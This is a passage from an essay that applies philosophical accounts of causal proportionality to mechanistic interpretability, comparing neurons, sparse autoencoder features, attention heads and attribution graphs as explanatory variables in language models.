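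Gebharter and Eronen weight each value of the cause by how often it naturally occurs. Pocheville and colleagues distinguish actual from potential causal influence, and we can think of natural frequencies as measuring actual influence and an even distribution as measuring potential influence. Natural frequencies seem right for explaining a model's typical behaviour, but they give very little weight to rare states. If the first feature occurs 1% of the time, the first output has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so even a perfect explanation of it conveys almost no information on average. To explain rare behaviour, researchers therefore need interventions that produce it more often than ordinary inputs do. They should report the distribution they choose along with the score.

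### Descriptions that lose information

The grouping rule requires exactly equal probabilities, which are uncommon outside toy examples. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, illustrate the difficulty with invented probabilities for the age at which people die, depending on what they smoke:

| | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
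| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

The rule keeps Marlboro separate from other brands because their probabilities differ slightly, at 0.026 and 0.024. Yet if the three interventions are equally likely, merging the brands loses only about 0.00004 of the 0.071 bits that smoking carries about age at death. The corresponding rule for effects has the opposite problem, because it merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or over, which have the same probability in every row. Gebharter and Eronen expect small differences like the one between the brands to be very common in the brain, and the same is surely true of large neural networks. Applied strictly, the first rule would put almost every activation vector in its own group.

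In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo object that Woodward's (P*) favours more detailed causal variables than people do. People say that smoking causes lung cancer, even though the number and type of cigarettes also matter, whereas (P*) favours the variable that distinguishes brands. People accept lossy compression, a simpler description that omits some real dependence. This is awkward for Woodward, who treats how people actually reason about causes as evidence of how they ought to.

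In later work, Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, define the loss from replacing a variable C with a coarser variable Ĉ as

L = I(C; E) − I(Ĉ; E).

For the first output of the small network, replacing the pair with the first-feature variable loses nothing, while replacing it with neuron 1 loses 0.5 bits. Kinney and Lombrozo don't divide by the entropy of the cause, because they see no reason why the probabilities of a variable's values should affect how compressed it is. They call one variable more compressed than another only if it merges the other's values. By this standard, neuron 1 and the first-feature variable are both more compressed than the pair, but we can't compare the two.

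They also ran six experiments with 2,364 participants in total. Participants generally preferred more compressed causal claims when compression lost no information. When it did lose information, they tolerated the loss more if the missing information was irrelevant to a decision they had to make. These results support the claim that people accept lossy descriptions, though the experiments concerned general causal claims and not explanations of single events.

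To decide how much loss is acceptable, Kinney (2018), in *Getting the details just right*, suggests including exactly the information that the person receiving the explanation would pay for. Suppose an insurance agent never sells life insurance to smokers. Learning how many cigarettes an applicant has smoked wouldn't change her decision, so "he smokes" is detailed enough for her. If she would insure light smokers, the number is worth paying for, and an explanation that includes it is better. Kinney's *On the Explanatory Depth and Pragmatic Value of Coarse-Grained, Probabilistic, Causal Explanations* argues that proportionality does not generally favour more abstract explanations when causes are probabilistic, then develops this suggestion into a formal measure.

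We can write the price of learning C before choosing an action a as

V(C) = Σ q(c) maxₐ Σ P(e | do(c)) u(a, e) − maxₐ Σ P(e) u(a, e),

where u(a, e) is the payoff from taking action a when the effect is e, and the inner sums run over the values of E. The first term is the expected payoff of someone who knows the value of C and acts accordingly, and the second is that of someone who has to act without knowing it.

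Suppose the network's second output is now random, firing with probability 0.98 for the first feature, 0.90 for the second, and 0 for the other two. The four features are again equally likely. The grouping rule separates the first two features, while neuron 1 merges them and loses 0.011 of the 0.845 bits of information available about the output. An operator has to decide whether to block the output before seeing whether it fires, and letting it fire results in a loss of 10.

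If blocking costs 1, the operator should block whenever neuron 1 is at 1, whichever of the two features is active. Knowing the value of neuron 1 cuts the expected cost from 1 to 0.5, and knowing both neurons cuts it no further. If blocking costs 9.5, the operator should block for the first feature, where letting the output through has an expected cost of 9.8, but not for the second, where it costs 9. The operator can't tell from neuron 1 which feature is active, so knowing its value doesn't reduce the expected cost, while knowing both neurons reduces it by 0.075. The extra 0.011 bits from knowing both neurons therefore help the operator when blocking costs 9.5 but not when it costs 1.

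Gebharter and Eronen's proportionality measure also allows some loss. In this example it gives neuron 1 a score of 0.72 and the exact three-way grouping 0.51. That ranking would suit the first operator but not the second. The measure trades detail against simplicity at a fixed rate that neither operator's decision justifies.

Kinney and Watson use payoffs to construct groups automatically, but their rule is much cruder than Kinney's price. It puts the interventions with the highest expected payoff in one group and all others in a second. With their payoffs for smoking, which include the enjoyment of it, not smoking is worth 1,947, Marlboro 1,772 and other brands 1,729. The rule therefore merges the two kinds of smoking, as intended, but it would also put drinking poison in the same group. It would group a change that makes a chat model slightly curt with one that makes it dangerous, if a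 third option were better than both. Such groups may be enough for someone who can always choose the best option, but they explain poorly.

In a comment on *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Woodward replied that he had been thinking of cases in which compression loses practically nothing, such as describing a gas by its temperature and pressure. Nobody needs a payoff function to see that the loss is insignificant there. He finds it plausible that people make trade-offs in other cases, and distinguishes two kinds. Sometimes we give up detail for another goal of causal reasoning, as when we say "smoking causes lung cancer" because it applies to more situations than a claim about one brand. At other times we give up detail to save the effort of collecting, remembering or communicating it.

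But he doubts that one rate of exchange is correct for everybody. If people's rates vary with their circumstances, he thinks we learn little by saying that each person maximises some payoff function. He allows that an individual with a known, well-defined loss function may be different.

The two operators are cases of this kind, and assigning payoffs works well for them. But researchers who publish an explanation of a network usually don't know what decisions its readers will face, so it is better to report how much information each merger loses, and under which interventions, than to build one set of payoffs into the description. From the probabilities 0.98 and 0.90, the first operator could decide that neuron 1 is enough, and the second could see why both neurons are needed.

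## Single neurons as causes

In the two-neuron network, neuron 1 was an exactly proportional cause of one output and a poor cause of the other. Critics of neuron-level explanation think real neurons are usually poor causes. We can use Yablo's two conditions to state exactly what makes a neuron a poor cause.

A single neuron's state may not be enough for the effect, because the effect can also depend on other neurons. For example, neuron 1 being at 1 didn't screen off the pair's state from the first output, because neuron 2 also had to be at 1.

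A neuron's exact value may also not be *required*, because it varies with features irrelevant to the effect. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3f₁ + f₂, where each feature is 0 or 1, and a later unit fires whenever the activation is above 2. The activation is 4 when both features are present. Without the second feature, it would have been 3 and the later unit would still have fired, so the activation's being above 2 screens off its being exactly 4.

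If an effect doesn't require a neuron's exact value, we can still cite that neuron and describe its value more coarsely. It is a more serious problem for a single-neuron explanation if the neuron isn't enough for the effect, because then no description of that neuron alone will help and we have to include others.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that images generated to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not some subtle property that cats and cars share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons seem to be common. *Superposition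 is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in another small language model.

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* infers from examples like these that individual neurons have no consistent relationship to a network's behaviour. The inference needs another step, because the examples concern what makes a neuron fire, whereas proportionality concerns what its firing does. Like neuron 1, a neuron that fires for both cats and cars could be proportional if the later layers treated both alike. A classifier that has to tell cats from cars is unlikely to do that, so this neuron's firing is probably not enough to produce the label "cat". But we infer this from the classifier's task, not from what makes the neuron fire.

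Olah and colleagues give a reason to expect problems with a neuron's effects too. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections between meanings, and it can hardly be right for all of them. The first neuron will often affect the second in unwanted ways, which other neurons have to correct.

The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied it in 2022 with toy models trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. As Shi and colleagues recount, the models used superposition when the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent. In the simplest case, one number encodes two features, for example as h = f₁ − f₂. If the features rarely occur together, ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) recovers the second almost perfectly. A linear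 decoder leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained.

The number h is polysemantic, yet "h is above zero" is nearly proportional to any effect that depends only on whether the first feature is present. The exact value of h is more specific than such an effect requires, since a change from −2 to −3 reflects only the second feature. Using a threshold avoids this problem, but it stops working with more features per dimension. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, no threshold on the first neuron separates the second feature from the third.

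Neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron, which either fires or doesn't, and four features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, all are equally likely, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

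A neuron that fires only for A carries 0.811 bits about which feature is present, while one that fires for either A or B carries 1 bit. The loss favors information about the next token, whether or not a neuron matches a single feature.

The polysemantic neuron in this example is also an exactly proportional cause of the model's output. The model makes the same prediction for A as for B, so the prediction doesn't require A, and "A or B is present" screens off A's presence. We might still object that "A or B" is an unnatural or incohesive property, but that objection isn't about proportionality.

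Bricken and colleagues first tried to prevent polysemantic neurons in real models by making activations sparse during training. Even when they let only one neuron be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons weren't cleanly interpretable. They then trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, producing dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In the dictionary they studied most closely, which had 4,096 features, they found several that acted as specific causal units and didn't correspond to any neuron. So some of the useful variables in that model are not single neurons, though others may be.

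### Neurons that track one feature

InceptionV1 also contains curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern the neurons' inputs. Images generated to excite a detector contain curves, as do the photographs that excite it most, and it responds as expected to artificial curves. When the researchers rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation began firing.

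The other three concern the network's connections. The weights leading into a detector form a recognisable algorithm for finding curves, and the later neurons that use it detect shapes such as circles and spirals. The researchers also set the weights of some artificial curve detectors by hand, and these behaved much like the originals. The researchers can't rule out that something else occasionally excites the neurons, but their evidence is much better than the evidence for a label based on the images that excite a neuron most, because it covers effects as well as inputs.

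Even a neuron with one clear meaning can be the wrong cause to cite. If a later unit responds to a curve in any orientation, citing the detector for one orientation adds a detail that the response doesn't require, like citing scarlet as the cause of Sophie's pecking when she would have pecked at any red.

### Small circuits of neurons in ordinary models

For several years researchers assumed that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of dictionary features. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement, where a model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributed to Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the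 modified model on 40 new pairs.

About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference, and removing them destroyed almost all of it. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000 in total. The researchers count a neuron separately at each token. Circuits of SAE features that performed equally well were no smaller. Results were similar for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

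The earlier assumption came partly from an ambiguity in the word "neuron". Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP's output, which the second matrix produces by mixing the activations. Circuits made of these coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits made of the activations. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations do better because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes features more likely to align with individual activations. A better method of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

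This result has some limits. The researchers removed only MLP neurons, so 200 neurons are enough only when attention is left intact. The circuits are also much less compact if we count connections. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to preserve 80% of the preference. Since the test sets the other neurons to their averages, it doesn't show what would happen if they took other values.

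The test also doesn't show that the exact activations of the 200 neurons are required. The researchers looked at a circuit of 500 neurons for sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have". Many of the neurons at the subject and the next word encode whether the subject is singular or plural, and many at the last word encode whether the verb should be singular or plural. If only one fact about the subject matters, a list of several hundred activations contains a lot of unnecessary detail.

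### The wrong grain or the wrong set?

To separate these possibilities, suppose nine neurons are each on or off, independently and with equal probability, and a later unit fires if at least five are on. The effect, whether the later unit fires, has an entropy of 1 bit.

| Cause | Information about the effect | Entropy of the cause | Proportionality, I / H(C, E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 0.055 | 1 | 0.03 |
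| All nine neurons | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| At least five on, or fewer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a unit fires when at least five of its nine input neurons are on. One neuron being on isn't enough to make the unit fire, because firing depends mostly on the other eight. An exact pattern of all nine can be enough, but no single pattern is required, since 256 different patterns make the unit fire. The condition that at least five are on is both enough and required. It still describes neurons, but it describes all nine coarsely rather than one in detail.

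Dictionary features have a similar relation to neurons. An SAE calculates its features from a layer's activations, so the activations together fix every feature's value and are at least as informative as the features about any effect within the network. A feature and the layer's full set of neurons therefore form a coarse-fine pair, and the feature may be the more economical of the two. A feature and a single polysemantic neuron don't form such a pair, because neither fixes the other's value.

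Polysemanticity therefore shows that a single neuron is often the wrong choice of cause, but it doesn't show that explanations should avoid neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found that small combinations of polysemantic neurons can represent a concept cleanly. They showed this by decoding the concepts, not by intervening on the neurons.

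The Dallas circuit in Llama provides some causal evidence. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the two neurons in its "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states. The two neurons in the "Dallas" group have less specific descriptions than the group's name. One responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". We wouldn't cite any of these neurons alone based on its description, but together they may narrow down the answer.

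Citing a set of neurons instead of a single one makes an explanation longer. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they recommend finding principled ways to group them. Grouping neurons by their effects means looking for a coarser variable, such as "at least five are on". If nobody can find one, a set of neurons may be a poor explanation even if it carries all the relevant information.

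Williams and colleagues argue that the right decomposition of a network depends on what researchers want to explain or control, and that no single decomposition is the true one. Proportionality supports a version of this view, because the neuron that switches Llama between capitals and states helps explain why it outputs a capital rather than a state, but not why it outputs Austin rather than Sacramento.

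### Training a network to have proportional neurons

Which description of a network is best depends on how the network was trained. If Sophie's trainer had rewarded her only for pecking at scarlet, then scarlet would be the proportional cause of her pecks and red would be too general. Similarly, we might train a network so that a few neurons are proportional to each behaviour. Proportionality would still be a relation between a description and an effect, but training would have made a short description possible.

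Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

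They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that achieved a given accuracy with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

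The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a neuron or a single channel that attention or the residual stream uses. One neuron is active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The sign of the second neuron is close to a proportional cause of the model predicting a double mark rather than a single one.

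Another task shows that the sign of a variable isn't always enough to explain a model's behavior. The model has to close either one list or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and stores the result in one channel. Longer text lowers the average, so the channel's value depends on length as well as nesting depth. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close too few brackets in long nested lists, and it did. Such lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. "The list is nested" would therefore be too coarse an explanation of what these models do, even though the correct answer depends only on whether the list is nested.

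The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

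The neurons aren't all monosemantic either, especially in circuits for harder tasks, which fits the earlier argument that training can favour polysemantic neurons. Gao and colleagues also say that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a strict test. One of its two parts requires that values of a node be interchangeable whenever the explanation treats them as equivalent, which is very close to requiring definite effects. The circuits passed this part on some tasks but not others.

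### Are the small circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search could also find circuits that the model didn't use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

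In another test, the model had to match "him" or "her" to the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The whole model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts, so it must have used a different method. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit and in the whole model.

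A search that can switch off thousands of nodes can find combinations whose effects happen to cancel. The remaining nodes are then enough to produce the behaviour in the reduced model but not in the original. Drori attributes the problem to the search, not to sparse training, and adds that setting nodes to zero instead of to their averages may have made it worse. A commenter on Drori's post suspects that neuron circuits in ordinary models have the same fault, but hasn't checked. The agreement circuits in Llama should be less vulnerable, because Arora and colleagues ranked neurons one at a time instead of searching for a combination that scored well.

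Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights without searching for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they set one MLP weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They accepted the rule only if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

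On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's. Only 1.5% passed in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training therefore seems to make single weights easier to describe, regardless of any doubts about the circuits. Most nonzero weights still have no short description that passes.

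Removing weights after training doesn't have the same benefit, at least in image classifiers. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, then trained it further to recover some accuracy. The remaining weights formed more clearly separated groups. But the circuit for recognising a class, which took up 15% of the nodes in the original model, grew by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points with the main pruning method. Individual neurons were no better at distinguishing classes than in the original model.

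The difference may arise because Gao and colleagues' models did much of their learning under the constraint. They began dense and became sparser during the first half of training, so they had time to reorganise their computations. The two studies also used different tasks and kinds of data, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

A sparse model's circuit explains that model's behaviour, but a dense model may produce the same behaviour in another way. Gao and colleagues have begun to address this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. In one test, they changed one channel of the sparse model from its value for a double quotation mark to its value for a single quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with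 a single quotation mark. Changing one channel of the sparse model was enough to specify a change to many coordinates of the dense model.

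## Attention heads and layers compared with learned features

To trace a circuit, researchers must first choose its nodes. They can use the attention heads and MLP layers that the architecture provides, as Wang and colleagues did with heads for the indirect-object task. Or they can use features that a second network learns from the model's activations, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the Dallas sentence.

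Yablo's definition can't settle this choice, because a head and a feature are not related as red is to scarlet. One head can carry many features, and many heads can contribute to one feature. Suppose head A adds (1, 2) to the residual stream, head B adds (1, −1), and a later neuron fires if the first coordinate of the total is at least 2. A's output alone isn't enough to make the neuron fire. The neuron also doesn't require A's exact output, since A's second coordinate could be anything. The first coordinate of the total is a feature that spans both heads, and its being at least 2 is proportional to the firing. But to predict what would happen if we removed head A, we also need to know that A supplied half of that coordinate.

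Woodward's (P*) still applies, because we can use it to compare explanations, whatever variables they use, by how fully they represent what the effect depends on. So we need to know which interventions' results each kind of circuit predicts correctly.

### Circuits of heads and layers

Heads and MLP layers all add to the residual stream, so the input to a later head is a sum with one term for each earlier head and MLP layer. Each term is a connection, or edge, that researchers can patch by replacing that term alone with its value from a run on a counterfactual prompt, such as one with the names swapped. If the answer hardly changes, they can prune the edge.

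Testing every edge in this way takes too long on large models. Attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient instead:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a.

Here a is the original activation, a′ is the counterfactual one, and m measures the behaviour. The estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient at a is not typical of the gradients between a and a′. Suppose m = max(0, a − 1), and we change a from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the two activations. At 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 the gradients are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, so the estimate is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

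Other methods learn a mask, which assigns each edge a number that sets how much of it to keep. Training preserves the model's output while pushing most of these numbers towards zero.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB*, compares such methods by the faithfulness of the circuits they find:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)).

"Empty" means that everything is ablated, so f is 0 for a circuit that recovers none of the behaviour and 1 for one that matches the model. The benchmark measures f for circuits of many sizes and reports the average distance from 1, so lower scores are better. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, random circuits scored 0.75, the better of two methods that chose whole nodes scored 0.27, and the best methods that chose edges scored 0.02 or 0.03. On the harder science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.74, the best node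 method scored 0.67, and the best edge method scored 0.18.

Nodes do worse partly because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges toward size when the node is included. But this reflects a real difference in grain, since the claim that a head matters covers every later use of its output, while an edge specifies which later part uses it.

More exact measurement doesn't always find better circuits. Patching every edge exactly gave the best score on GPT-2, but on Qwen 2.5 it scored 0.49 (lower is better), compared with 0.02 for a method based on integrated gradients. The researchers used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. Testing edges one at a time also can't show the effect of removing several together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. One team noticed that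 some edges help on some prompts and hurt on others, and filtered these out by resampling the prompts. Its method matched or beat the best earlier scores on several tasks, but scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where a simpler method had scored 0.09.

### What these circuits explain

A circuit can be faithful and still tell us little about a particular task. Li and Subramani tested this by ablating one task's circuit and measuring the damage to other tasks, such as addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10% of heads and MLP layers. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half the prompts. They then did the same with individual neurons.

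With the method based on integrated gradients, circuits of heads and layers were very consistent. For a typical combination of model and task, 89% of the circuit for a single prompt belonged to the task's circuit. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For neurons, the overlap was only 4%, but the difference in accuracy loss was 29.4 points. A second method also found a much smaller difference for heads and layers (5.4 points) than for neurons (26.8).

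In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP layers and three heads. One of those heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. The model needs these parts to work out that 47 + 63 = 110, but it also needs them for science questions. Citing them helps to explain why the model can answer at all, but not why it answers "110" rather than "111". They are too general to explain the specific answer, much as "the triangle was coloured" is too general to explain why Sophie pecked.

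Some heads and layers are specific to a task. When Li and Subramani ablated only those in the addition circuit but not in the circuit it was paired with, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks. Addition was the only task where they found this. Because they removed whole heads and layers, their experiments can't rule out that a head has a specific role that would show up only if part of its output were changed. *MIB* has some evidence that this happens. For the four heads in GPT-2 that carry the repeated name's position and identity, using learned directions within the heads instead of whole heads reduced the error in predicting the model's logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity.

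### Circuits of sparse autoencoder features

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits in 2024 to get more specific nodes. The method has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the activations at each point of interest in the model.
2. Write each activation vector as x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and e is the error.
3. Estimate the effect of each feature on the output, usually from gradients.
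4. Keep the features with the largest effects and the connections between them.

Adding the error term e back keeps the model's outputs exactly the same when the SAEs are inserted. But e contains whatever the SAEs missed. Suppose an activation is 10 and the SAE reconstructs 7 of it from one feature. If we switch off the feature and leave e alone, the activation falls only to 3. If the remaining 3 carries the same information as the feature, we will underestimate how much that information matters.

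In Li and Subramani's experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. The unexplained variance may or may not matter to the task, so we can't infer from these figures how much of the behaviour the features miss. Arora and colleagues count such errors as a reason to prefer neurons, which need no reconstruction. In their own comparison, they included the error as a node in the SAE circuit if it scored high enough.

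Li and Subramani found that feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. On average, 17% of the features in a prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9% for neurons and over 90% for heads and layers. Ablating the task's own feature circuit removed 28% more of the model's original accuracy than ablating another task's. The difference was 30% for neurons and about zero for heads and layers. Li and Subramani tested one model with one set of SAEs, but Arora and colleagues also found that feature circuits were no smaller than neuron circuits. Together, these results suggest that the large gain in specificity comes from using finer units, whether neurons or features.

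Features that appear consistently across prompts may not be the ones that determine the answer. In the indirect-object task, removing the 256 features shared by most prompts left Gemma's accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features divided the probability of the right name by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A better explanation of the general behaviour would use a variable such as "the name that occurs once", whose values are realised by different features on different prompts.

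### Replacing the model to trace it

Anthropic's attribution graphs use features to describe the computation on a single prompt. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

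ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over k from 1 to ℓ,

where a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k and W(k→ℓ) contains their contributions to layer ℓ. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for having many active features.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so easy cases don't inflate this figure. Even so, the replacement is too inaccurate to use in place of the original model.

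The researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the local version adds the reconstruction error to the transcoder's outputs, which preserves the original MLP outputs. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because even a useless dictionary would match perfectly if we added back everything it missed.

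With these quantities fixed, the edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s multiplied by a weight, and the total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, a source with activation 2 and weight 1.5 contributes 3. If the only other input is 1 from an error node, a quarter of the input to t comes from something we can't interpret. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so we can't trace that part any further back.

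Errors matter more along longer paths. If they supplied a fifth of the input at every step, features would account for 64% of the influence over two steps and 41% over four. Cross-layer features help by shortening the paths. In one example, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. In another, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to input tokens rather than error nodes, compared with 37% for single-layer transcoders.

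A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87 out of 1, and one with 55 nodes scored 0.70. They then group similar features by hand. In the phrase "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For the acronym, only the word's first letter, D, matters, and all three features promote the same later features. Grouping them informally applies the rule that merges states with the same effect. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

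### Testing the Dallas graph

In the graph for the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Besides the path through "Texas" and the direct path from "Dallas", the graph has a path on which "capital" features promote "say a capital" features, which promote "say Austin" features.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's claims on Claude itself. They set each group to a negative multiple of its normal activation and measured the effect on the other groups and the output. They chose the labels and groups before seeing the results.

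| Group suppressed | Effect on other groups | Model's new answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes | other state capitals |
| "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" hardly changes | |
| "say a capital" | | words that aren't capitals |

These tests show that whether the model names a capital depends on features in the "capital" path, while which capital it names depends on features in the state path. A list of important heads wouldn't show this, because each head could contribute to both parts of the answer.

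The researchers also replaced the Texas features with California features, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". Suppressing the Texas features shows only that they matter, whereas the swap shows what the answer would have been with a different state. When they substituted places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to inject the features more strongly. The variable "which place contains the city" may therefore be too coarse for this circuit.

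Some results in the table are better evidence than others. When researchers intervene on cross-layer features, they hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on features before that layer agree with the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues rightly give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### What attribution graphs leave out

The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why the model attended to "Dallas". They can therefore miss real causes. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns. By (P*), a circuit of heads would better explain such an effect, because it can include how the attention patterns are computed.

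The graphs also predict the effects of interventions imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the resulting changes in activation pointed in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over subsequent layers.

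Cross-layer transcoders can even be wrong in a systematic way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known circuit, in which the transcoder rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The usual penalty for active features can encourage this. A simple case shows what goes wrong. Let x, y and z each be 0 or 1, and suppose the network computes

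a = ReLU(x + y − 1) in one layer, and
b = ReLU(a + z − 1) in the next.

A single early feature, ReLU(x + y + z − 2), has the same value as b for all eight inputs, so a transcoder could use it to write b's value directly. But if all three inputs are 1 and we set a to 0, b falls from 1 to 0, while the early feature stays at 1. The transcoder would therefore produce the correct output for every input but omit b's dependence on a.

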